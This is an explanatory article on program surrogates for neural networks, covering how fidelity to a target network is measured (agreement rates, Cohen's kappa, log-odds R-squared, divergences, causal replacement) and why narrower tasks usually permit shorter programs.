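# Task-Restricted Program Surrogates for Neural Networks: Fidelity, Complexity and Generalisation

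## What it means for a program to stand in for a neural network

A program surrogate is readable code that gives the same outputs as a trained neural network, or one part of it, on a stated set of inputs. The network that the code imitates is called the target network. Researchers build program surrogates because a person can read code line by line and test it with ordinary software tools, while the inside of a network consists of numbers, often billions of them. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. It takes its search methods from program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification, which in this case is agreement with the network. A program that agreed with a large language model on everything people type into it would be far too long to read, so researchers ask for agreement on one narrow task.

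### Why the weights do not read as rules

A neural network is a function from numbers to numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to each sum. The results feed the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data. Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the trained weights and the architecture (which layer feeds which) fully specify what the network does on every possible input.

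In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained small networks to play Atari games. Each network takes in the 128 bytes of the console's memory, passes them through two layers of 64 units and scores 18 possible actions, which requires 13,586 weights. These weights completely describe how the network plays, but they contain no names, conditions or branches. If the network follows anything like the rule "move left when the ball is to the left", that rule is spread across many multiplications that also contribute to the network's other decisions.

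Some researchers hoped to understand neural networks one neuron, or unit in a layer, at a time. Early work on image models discouraged this because some neurons looked polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes that reading of the evidence and estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

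Even if that is right, understanding individual neurons is not enough to understand the network. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone who understood each of those neurons would have a very long list of descriptions but still no rule for what the network computes.

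Language models can sometimes tell what a network has learned to do from its raw weights. GPT-6 Astra did so for small networks in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). Kundu repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 5.5, under controls, and got mixed results. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained and named three of four Atari games. But when asked which language a text model had learned, it answered "English" in all 15 attempts, although the three models had learned Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Naming a game also falls far short of writing a rule that reproduces the network's moves.

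A full account of a large network is still a distant goal. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued one for years, and Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now puts more effort into research likely to help safety work within 18 months. Restricting the task also narrows the goal, since the program only has to stand in for the network on that task.

### The terms, in one small case

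Suppose that someone asks a large language model whether a named month has 31 days, always in the same words, and accepts only yes or no. There are twelve inputs. Suppose also that the model gets all twelve right. One line of Python then reproduces its behaviour:

`return month not in {"February", "April", "June", "September", "November"}`

The task distribution is the set of inputs on which the surrogate has to match the network, together with how often each one comes up. Here the inputs are the twelve months, and their frequencies matter because real users might ask about February far more often than about July. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the choice of inputs also affects how hard a network is to interpret.

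Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's, whether or not the network is right. Task accuracy is how often the surrogate's outputs are correct by the task's standard. If the network wrongly gave September 31 days but got every other month right, a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the same mistake, and its task accuracy would be eleven out of twelve. A program that followed the true calendar would be more accurate but less faithful. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that matched a network closely but, in several cases, predicted the data worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

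Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, distinguish empirical surrogates, which need to agree with the network only on a finite sample, from faithful ones, which must give identical outputs everywhere in the chosen domain. For the twelve months, the two requirements coincide because every input can be checked. Most tasks have too many inputs for that.

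Program length is the size of the surrogate in a fixed language, counted in bits, lines, branches or terms. The language has to stay fixed because program length doesn't count code that a richer language already provides. With a calendar library, for example, the list of five names shrinks to a single call.

If the input is misspelled as "Febuary", the line above returns yes, because the misspelling is not on its list of exceptions. A programmer could instead have listed the seven long months and returned yes only for those. That version gives the same answers on all twelve month names, but it returns no for "Febuary", which is correct by luck, and no for "Janury", which is wrong. The two programs give opposite answers on every other string, including French and German month names that are spelled differently from the English ones. The language model would presumably answer correctly despite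 the misspellings. Neither program predicts what the model does when someone asks it about leap years or for a poem. A change from the inputs used to build a surrogate to the inputs on which people later rely on it is a distribution shift, and perfect fidelity on the twelve months does not guarantee fidelity after such a shift.

A third program numbers the months from 1 to 12, adds 1 to the number from August onwards, and answers yes if the result is odd. It also gets all twelve months right. The network might hold something like a stored list, do something like this arithmetic, or recall each month's length and compare it with 31. The twelve answers are not enough to tell which. A behavioural surrogate is a program fitted only to the network's inputs and outputs, with no claim about how the network computes. A researcher who offers a mechanistic surrogate claims both that the program matches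 the network's outputs and that its steps mirror the network's internal computation.

That claim needs evidence from inside the network, such as from causal replacement, which means putting the program in place of a network component and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, do this with attention heads, the components of a language model that control how much each token draws on the others. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of open language models used as proxies for closed ones, distinguishes observational, causal and structural agreement. It finds that two models can match in their predictions, or in their mechanisms, and still differ in attribution, or how much each part of the input contributes to the output.

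### What a program surrogate is easily confused with

A program can perform the same task as a neural network without imitating it. Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes a short program that detects when laboratory mice are sniffing. It answers yes if two mice are close together or if their accelerations differ only slightly. Its accuracy is 0.87, against 0.89 for a recurrent neural network. But the synthesis system, NEAR, fitted the program to labelled data, and the network was used only for comparison. These accuracies are weak evidence of fidelity, because with error rates of 13% and 11% on the same test data, the program and network could disagree on anywhere from 2% to 24% of cases. Fitting the program to the network's outputs instead of the labels would make it a surrogate. PIRL and VIPER, which Chaudhuri classes as distillation methods, take a similar approach. They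 train a neural network to control an agent, then search for a program that behaves as much like the network as possible.

Other researchers make the model interpretable from the start. Some write programs in a small language called RASP and compile them into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Others train modified transformers that can be converted into discrete programs. Hayes and colleagues point out that these approaches need a constrained architecture or training from scratch, whereas a program surrogate is made for a network that already exists. Vidal and Ferry summarise Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that inherently interpretable models are preferable where the stakes are high, because an approximate surrogate adds a further layer of opacity and possible error. That is a good reason not to train an opaque network when an interpretable model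 would do as well, but it is less helpful to someone who has to understand a language model already in use.

An explanation in plain English is different again, because nobody can run it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" to the output on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, and a reader could easily miss the omission. A program written to reproduce what the neuron adds would have to produce "John" on both prompts, and a test would show whether it did. The program could also replace the neuron in the running model.

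In interpretability, a circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of the units and connections that carry out some job. The standard example is the induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns. If A B appears in the text and A appears again later, the model predicts B. As Kundu recounts, the circuit combines two attention heads. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it, and a head in a later layer uses the result to find what followed A last time. Finding the circuit shows which parts of the network do the computation, but those parts are still matrices of weights. The corresponding program is short. It looks up the last earlier occurrence of the current token and returns the token after it. A known circuit strongly supports calling such a program mechanistic.

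The word "surrogate" is also commonly used for the reverse, a neural network that stands in for a program. *Programming with Neural Surrogates of Programs* (Renda, Ding and Carbin, 2021) trains a neural network to imitate llvm-mca, a processor simulator of about 10,000 lines of code. The network runs 1.6 times as fast as the simulator and deviates from its predictions by 9.1% on average. Measured against a real processor, the network's error is 27.1%, largely because the simulator itself is off by 25.0%, so fidelity and accuracy differ here too. The more recent *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) also turns readable input into weights. It converts a description in ordinary language into a small neural component, for jobs that are hard to capture in clean rules, such as flagging important log lines.

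### Fidelity minus size

Most methods for building program surrogates pursue some version of one objective:

$$g^{*} = \arg\max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \big[\, F_D(g, h) - \lambda \, \ell(g) \,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the target network, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of programs the chosen language allows, $F_D$ is fidelity on the task distribution $D$, $\ell(g)$ is the length of program $g$, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra unit of length. Vidal and Ferry write the same objective as a minimisation of $L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$, where $L$ is disagreement with the network and $R$ is complexity. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, balance simplicity against faithfulness on a "use set" of inputs, and warn that higher-fidelity surrogates often grow too large to read. Some methods impose a hard limit instead of a penalty, such as a maximum depth for a decision tree.

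The months example shows the trade-off between fidelity and length. Suppose each program answers yes except for the names on a list, and its length is the number of names. With an empty list, the program always answers yes and matches the model on seven of the twelve months, a fidelity of 0.58. Each correct exception adds one twelfth, or about 0.083. All five exceptions are therefore worth including if the penalty per name is 0.05, but none is if the penalty is 0.1, and the best program then always answers yes.

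If half of all questions concern February and the other eleven months share the rest equally, getting February right adds 0.5 to fidelity, and getting any other exception right adds about 0.045. With $\lambda = 0.06$, the best program is then `return month != "February"`, which has a fidelity of about 0.82. The network is the same in all these cases, and the programs differ only because the researcher chose a different $D$ or $\lambda$, so a surrogate published without both is hard to interpret.

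Whether the approach is useful for real networks depends on the answers to three questions about this formula. The first is how much shorter the program gets as $D$ narrows, and whether the reduction comes from the task or from the language of the program. The second is how to check $F_D$ when there are far more than twelve inputs and the researcher has already used some of them to build the program. The third is whether the program still matches the network on inputs outside $D$, which have no weight in the objective.

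## How a surrogate's fidelity is measured, on one task and across several

Researchers measure the fidelity term $F_D$ in many ways, and a program can score well on one measure and badly on another. The right measure depends mainly on what someone wants to conclude from the program.

### Faithful, plausible or accurate

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that played no part in the prediction.

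Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also conclude that a test should not compare explanations with human-provided correct answers, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. Better decisions by users are weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

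Some explanations, such as decision trees and rule lists, can make decisions themselves. For these, Jacovi and Goldberg describe fidelity as how accurately the explanation mimics the model's decisions. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many published tests rely on this assumption, but do not defend it themselves. The programs for 31-day months are a counterexample, since they reach the same twelve answers by different steps.

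### Counting matching answers

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of $N$ test inputs on which the program $g$ and the network $h$ give the same answer:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,g(x_i) = h(x_i)\,]$$

Measuring how often a program agrees with the network doesn't require knowing the correct answers or having access to the network's internals, but a sample gives only an estimate. If the program agrees on 93 of 100 randomly drawn inputs, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. Even if it agrees on all 100, the true disagreement rate could be about 3%. The estimate applies only to the distribution the inputs were drawn from, so bounding agreement on other distributions requires further assumptions.

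High agreement is unavoidable when the program and the network are both accurate. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, notes that two models with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ disagree on at least $|e_1 - e_2|$ and at most $\min(e_1 + e_2, 1)$ of inputs. A program and a network that are each right 95% of the time must therefore agree on at least 90% of inputs, even if the programmer never looked at the network. One remedy in the survey is to report where the observed disagreement falls between these limits.

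Unequal answer frequencies cause a similar problem. Suppose a network answers "no" on 87 of 100 inputs. A program that always answers "no" then agrees with it 87% of the time, although it ignores the input. Now take a program that does look at the input:

| | Program answers yes | Program answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network answers yes | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Network answers no | 3 | 84 | 87 |
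| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

This program agrees with the network 93% of the time, only six points more than the constant one. Cohen's kappa makes the difference clearer by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two answered independently, each with its own answer frequencies. For the constant program, $p_e = 0.87 \times 1 + 0.13 \times 0 = 0.87$, which equals $p_o$, so kappa is 0. For the other program, $p_e = 0.13 \times 0.12 + 0.87 \times 0.88 \approx 0.78$, so kappa is $(0.93 - 0.78)/(1 - 0.78)$, or about 0.68.

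Kappa has weaknesses too. The same 93% agreement would give a kappa of 0.86 if the program and the network both answered "yes" half the time, so kappas from tasks with different answer frequencies are hard to compare. If both always give the same single answer, kappa is undefined. Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of the errors. The program in the table misses 4 of the network's 13 "yes" answers, which matters a great deal if "yes" means a payment looks fraudulent.

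Base rates this lopsided are common in real data. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 49 classification datasets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. The most common class covers more than 70% of cases in ten of them, and 93% in one. They note that 85% agreement on a two-class dataset this skewed is far less informative than 85% on a balanced ten-class dataset, where the most common class covers about 10%.

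When the output is a sequence, a fidelity measure has to specify whether a partial match counts. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, count an input as a match only if the program makes the same prediction as the network at every position the network was trained on, and they set their threshold at 90% of inputs. This is much stricter than averaging over positions. A program that matches at each of 50 positions with probability 0.99, independently, matches the whole sequence only about 60% of the time.

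Averaging over positions can also give a high score to a surrogate for the wrong task. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) studies circuits for string operations such as "copy", which reproduces a string, and "echo", which reproduces it and repeats the last symbol. The two outputs are identical until the end, so a circuit for "copy" can match most of the output for "echo". The paper therefore also scores circuits on just the positions where the two correct outputs differ.

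### Comparing confidence

A network that gives "yes" a probability of 51% and a surrogate that gives it 99% count as agreeing, although one is nearly undecided. To compare confidence as well, researchers often use log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes". Log-odds are zero at 50% and grow without limit as $p$ approaches certainty. R-squared on log-odds, in its usual form, is

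$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\ell_h(x_i) - \ell_g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (\ell_h(x_i) - \bar{\ell}_h)^2}$$

where $\ell_h$ and $\ell_g$ are the log-odds of the network and the program, and $\bar{\ell}_h$ is the network's average. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a program that always outputs the network's average scores 0.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, applied this measure to 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. GPT-6 Astra could query each model but not see inside it, and had to write a formula that reproduced the model's log-odds. On later patients, its formulas reached a mean R-squared of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard formula that an analyst fitted. The calculation doesn't use the patients' actual outcomes, so it measures fidelity rather than accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's formulas were also longer,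 with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's, which may explain part of the gap.

Neural networks were the hardest to reproduce, with a mean R-squared of 0.941. Liu and Yang also report the mean absolute difference in log-odds, which is easier to interpret than R-squared. For the neural networks it was 0.269, enough to move the predicted probability for a patient at even odds by about seven percentage points.

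R-squared can also stay high when a surrogate makes a large error for a few people. In some of the models, Liu and Yang lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions at once. These patients made up 6% to 13% of the total. The analyst's formula has no general way to express such combinations, but its R-squared was still at least 0.968 on every logistic regression model, including the altered copies.

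Some researchers report the squared correlation $r^2$ instead, which is more lenient because it ignores constant shifts and changes of scale. If a program's log-odds always exceed the network's by 3, $r^2$ is 1, but the two give opposite answers wherever the network's log-odds lie between −3 and 0.

With more than two possible answers, researchers compare whole probability distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a surrogate's distribution $q$ from the network's distribution $p$ is $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \log (p_c / q_c)$. It suits programs badly, because a program that returns a bare answer gives every other answer a probability of zero, and the divergence is then infinite wherever the network leaves those answers any chance. Mondorf and colleagues avoid it for comparisons across tasks because it has no upper limit. They use a normalised form of the Jensen-Shannon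 divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $m$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the network's and the program's output distributions, measured in bits, ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the program gives it 100%, the divergence is about 0.05.

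A surrogate can give mostly the same answers as the network but with very different confidence. One of the rules that Biloš and colleagues tested gives the same label as the network in 92% of cases and is about one point less accurate. But its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is 0.463, compared with 0.042 for the network. Someone who needed only the labels could use the rule, but its probabilities would be misleading.

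### Agreement on every input

Exact equivalence requires $g(x) = h(x)$ for every input in a stated domain. When there are too many inputs to try one by one, a solver can sometimes check this. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that uses a solver to shrink tree ensembles, which are models that combine the votes of many decision trees. The solver finds a smaller ensemble, then searches for an input on which the two ensembles give different outputs. If it finds one, it adds that input as a constraint and tries again. When no such input remains, the two ensembles are provably equivalent. Later versions require the outputs to match only on inputs that resemble the data, or only where the original ensemble is confident, which allows further compression.

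Transformers are harder to verify. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, note that the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. Their tool compares programs written in C-RASP, a small language for counting symbols in a sequence. It translates two programs into a language used for embedded systems, and an existing model checker then looks for an input on which their outputs differ. This can prove that a shortened program is equivalent to a longer one, but not that either matches the transformer it is meant to describe. The general problem is undecidable even for C-RASP, although the tool needed at most 300 seconds for each benchmark, including the search for a program.

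Exact equivalence does not depend on how often a program and the network disagree. A program that differs from the network only on a single input that nobody will ever enter fails the test, and so does one that differs half the time.

### Agreement when the input changes

A program may give the network's answers while relying on different parts of the input. To detect this, researchers change the input and compare how the outputs respond. *Surrogate Fidelity*, by Philippe Chlenski and colleagues at Meta, defines separate scores for predictions and for these responses:

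$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

$S$ is the surrogate, $T$ is the target, and $\Delta\ell$ is the change in log-odds after removing one segment of the prompt, such as a sentence. The mechanistic scores compare what the same removal does inside the two models. If $z$ is a model's final internal representation, a list of numbers, and $v$ is the direction in which "yes" and "no" differ, then

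$$F_{\text{mag}} = r^2(\|\Delta z_S\|, \|\Delta z_T\|), \qquad F_{\text{align}} = r^2(\cos(\Delta z_S, v_S), \cos(\Delta z_T, v_T))$$

$F_{\text{mag}}$ compares the size of the internal change, and $F_{\text{align}}$ compares how far the change points towards one answer. Another score compares how much attention each part of the prompt receives.

The team calculated these scores for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main benchmark was the validation set of BoolQ, which holds 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages. The median scores over pairs of models were:

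| Score | All eleven models | Five open models |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.718 | 0.650 |
| Attribution | 0.451 | 0.399 |
| Size of internal change | not available | 0.843 |
| Direction of internal change | not available | 0.201 |
| Attention (averaged) | not available | 0.904 |

The open models attended to similar parts of the prompt, and deletions changed their answers by similar amounts but in different directions. One model's attention predicted almost nothing about how deletions changed another model's answer (median $r^2$ of 0.002).

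Pooling questions whose correct answer is "true" with those whose answer is "false" raises the prediction scores. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, the pooled $r^2$ is 0.66, but it falls to 0.42 among the "true" questions and 0.35 among the "false" ones. Two models that mostly answer correctly give high log-odds to one group and low log-odds to the other, and this alone produces a correlation. Over all pairs, splitting the questions this way removes most of the apparent gap between prediction and attribution fidelity, because median prediction fidelity falls to 0.498 and 0.407 while attribution fidelity stays near 0.43 in both groups.

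The surrogates in these experiments are other language models, not programs. Prediction and attribution fidelity can also be measured for any program that outputs a score, because they depend only on outputs. A researcher can delete the same sentence from the input to both the program and the network. If the program returns only "yes" or "no", researchers can count how often a deletion flips both answers, which is a rougher substitute. Most of the internal scores cannot be computed for a program, because ordinary code has no representation vector or attention. Researchers also need access to the network's probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users cannot obtain those models' probabilities.

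Deleting text is only one possible test, and it can create inputs that neither system would normally receive. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) puts eight published criteria for explanations that score or select parts of the input into a common form. Jacovi and Goldberg complained of inconsistent definitions in 2020, and researchers still have to state which definition they are using.

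### Putting the program inside the network

In their causal replacement experiments, Hayes and colleagues choose programs for attention heads by Intersection-over-Union, a measure of overlap between predicted and actual attention, and then replace the heads with those programs. If the model's behaviour barely changes, the program may be a good copy, or the head may not have mattered. Replacement experiments therefore need deletion as a baseline. In TinyLlama-1.1B, deleting heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs until about a quarter of the heads had been deleted or replaced.

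One way to include the baseline is to build it into the score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, do this for circuits:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model's output favours the correct answer over an alternative, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with the circuit disabled as well. The same formula would work with a program in place of the circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full effect and 0 means it reproduces none of it, but scores can fall outside that range. A circuit that outperforms the full model scores above 1, which is a failure of fidelity despite the better performance.

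A good causal score does not show that the network uses a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues found one circuit for a dataset that mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the mixed circuit had evidently combined two mechanisms. A program could also combine two mechanisms with an if-statement, but the branch would be visible in its code.

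### A pass mark

Biloš and colleagues combine several measures into one test. They study tabular foundation models, networks that take a table with labelled rows and predict the labels of other rows without further training. They propose a short rule for each network's final step. For TabPFNv2 and Mitra, the rule is a vote among the labelled rows, weighted by the network's own attention. For TabICLv2, the rule assigns a row to the class whose average internal representation is nearest. The rules take these internal values as input, so they replace only the end of the computation.

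They call a rule faithful if it meets four criteria:

- its probabilities correlate with the network's at $r \ge 0.85$ on average
- its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the network's
- its answers agree with the network's at a kappa of at least 0.8 on held-out data
- it survives an intervention that preserves only the components named in the rule.

TabPFNv2's rule meets the joint standard on 40 of the 49 datasets and TabICLv2's on 43. Moving the correlation and accuracy thresholds by 0.05 changes these counts by only a few. Mitra's rule fails, and so does the corresponding rule for the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers.

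Whether a rule passes depends on how its results are combined across datasets. Mitra's rule fails because it is 4.5 points less accurate than the network on average. TabPFNv2's rule is 5.0 points less accurate on average, so it would also fail by that measure, but it is judged to pass because it passes on most datasets. If its average and its passes were calculated from the same accuracies, the nine datasets on which it does not pass must have an average gap of at least 14 points.

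The accuracy criterion also depends on correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude from a test of faithfulness. A rule could pass it by making as many mistakes as the network but on different rows. The kappa criterion guards against this. Replacing TabPFNv2's attention at the relevant layer with uniform attention cut accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. This shows that the network depends on that attention, but the study notes that later layers may still contribute when there are many classes.

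### Testing a surrogate on other tasks

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that judging faithfulness as yes or no is unproductive, because any simplification loses information and someone will eventually find an input that reveals the loss. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness, which can vary between tasks and regions of the input space.

Even within one task, test inputs can be more or less familiar. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) replaces language-model agents with fitted models and evaluates these surrogates at four levels. The easiest level is predicting a repeat measurement of a condition that appeared in training, and a harder one is predicting conditions left out of training. The other two test whether the conditions that a group of interacting agents creates for itself resemble the training data, and whether the surrogate predicts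 new group runs. A surrogate that does well on an ordinary test set may still fail on group runs, because its own actions change the inputs it receives next.

For several tasks, a natural format is a table with a row for each task on which someone built a surrogate and a column for each task on which they tested it. Suppose that a network labels texts as positive or negative, and that a researcher builds one program for each of four kinds of text. These agreement rates are invented:

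| Built on | Films | Restaurants | Products | Tweets | Mean | Worst | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 3 of 4 |
| Restaurants | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1 of 4 |
| Products | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 1 of 4 |
| Tweets | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1 of 4 |

Coverage is the number of tasks on which agreement reaches 0.90. The restaurant program has the highest mean agreement, the product program has the highest worst-case agreement, and the film program has the highest coverage. Someone who can check the kind of text before running the program might prefer the film program and not use it on tweets, while someone who can't check would be safer with the product program.

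These rankings depend on the coverage threshold and the mix of tasks. If the threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.80, the product program covers all four tasks and comes first. If seven in ten texts are tweets and the rest are divided equally among the other tasks, the tweet program has the highest weighted mean, at 0.89. Scores in different columns also may not be comparable, because a program that always answers "positive" would do well on any task where the network nearly always does the same. Adding a row for the best constant program, or using kappa, would reveal this.

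Researchers already use tables of this kind for circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) runs each task's circuit on the other tasks and divides the result by the score of the circuit built for that task. Most pairs score near zero, except close variants of the same task. One circuit, much larger than the others, does moderately well on unrelated tasks, probably because of its size, so a table for programs should give each program's length. Mondorf and colleagues use the same layout for their string operations, and *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses it for mappings that carry circuits from one model to another.

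These works present their results in the same layout but have no standard summary figure, and program surrogates seem to have no comparable convention. The closest thing to a coverage count comes from Rai and colleagues, who compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task and counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeded measurement noise. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other variant, in 7 neither did, and in 86 transfer worked in only one direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A table with one figure per pair of tasks would not show which direction works.

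## Why a narrower task usually allows a shorter program

Once researchers have chosen a fidelity measure, they can ask how short a program can be and still reach a given score. They usually expect a narrower task to allow a shorter program. If the program has to match the network on every input in the task, narrowing the task provably never makes the shortest program longer. But nearly all real surrogates make some mistakes, and when mistakes are allowed, narrowing the task can make the shortest program longer.

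### The shortest program for a given error

Let $f$ be the target network (called $h$ in the earlier formulas), $D$ the task distribution, and $e$ the share of inputs on which the program may disagree with the network. The shortest surrogate length is

$$L(f, D, e) = \min_g \{\, \ell(g) \;:\; \Pr_{x \sim D}[\,g(x) \neq f(x)\,] \le e \,\}$$

where $\ell(g)$ is the length of program $g$ in bits. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines the same quantity as the "explanation complexity function" and proves that allowing more error never makes the shortest program longer. Take the programs that list the months without 31 days, and measure length by the number of names. Then $L$ is 5 with no errors, 4 if the program may get one month in twelve wrong, and 0 if it may get five wrong.

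Rao measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed general-purpose language. Switching to another such language changes every length by at most a constant, because a programmer can put an interpreter for the old language in front of the program. The interpreter adds little to the length of a million-bit program, but it can easily be longer than a ten-line surrogate. Theorems that ignore constants are therefore of limited use for programs short enough to read.

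No algorithm can calculate $L$ in general. In their data compression experiments in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi approximate Kolmogorov complexity with standard compression techniques. Finding a surrogate of 500 bits proves that $L$ is at most 500, but a shorter one may exist. Searches tend to work better on small tasks, so an experiment that narrows the task may find a shorter program because the search came closer to $L$, even if $L$ did not change.

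### When no errors are allowed

A program that matches the network on every input in a set also matches it on every subset. With $e = 0$, removing inputs therefore never lengthens the shortest program, but it doesn't always shorten it. For example, a list of the months without 31 days needs five names for the whole year, three for January to June, and none for July and August. Removing only January from the year still leaves five names.

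Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, give an example with a small decision tree that classifies animals as fish or not. Their tool, pacX, searches for a logical formula that agrees with a model inside a region chosen by the user. It found these formulas for "fish":

| Region | Formula | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
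| All inputs | does not breathe and has fins | 2 |
| Does not breathe | has fins | 1 |
| Breathes | false | 1 |
| Has no fins | false | 1 |
| Gives milk | does not breathe and has fins | 2 |

Knowing whether an animal breathes or has fins makes the formula shorter, but knowing that it gives milk does not. This is presumably because the test inputs combined features at random and so included milk-giving animals that don't breathe. All mammals breathe, so if the task distribution had been limited to real animals, the program "false" would have been enough for those that give milk.

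Circuit designers call inputs that never occur "don't cares" and assign them whichever outputs give the smallest circuit. *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023) applies this idea to rules taken from a neural network, and gets shorter rules with the same accuracy by marking impossible combinations of inputs as don't cares. The savings can be large because most combinations never occur. A neuron with 30 yes/no inputs has a truth table of over a billion rows, but 60,000 training examples can reach at most 60,000 of them. *NullaNet* (2018) specifies each neuron's output only on the rows that the training data reach, so the specification grows in proportion to the training set, whereas a full truth table doubles with every extra input.

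### Counting programs

A counting argument shows how long programs have to be when the answers follow no pattern. There are at most $2^{k+1} - 1$ programs of $k$ bits or fewer, but there are $2^N$ functions that answer yes or no on each of $N$ inputs. With 1,000 inputs, programs of up to 989 bits can compute fewer than one in a thousand of these functions. Nearly every function therefore needs a program of about $N$ bits, roughly the length of a list of its answers.

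Allowing errors reduces this. A program that may be wrong on a share $e$ of the inputs can stand in for every function that differs from it on at most $eN$ of them. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, give the number of such functions as roughly $2^{N H(e)}$, where

$$H(e) = e \log_2 \frac{1}{e} + (1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}$$

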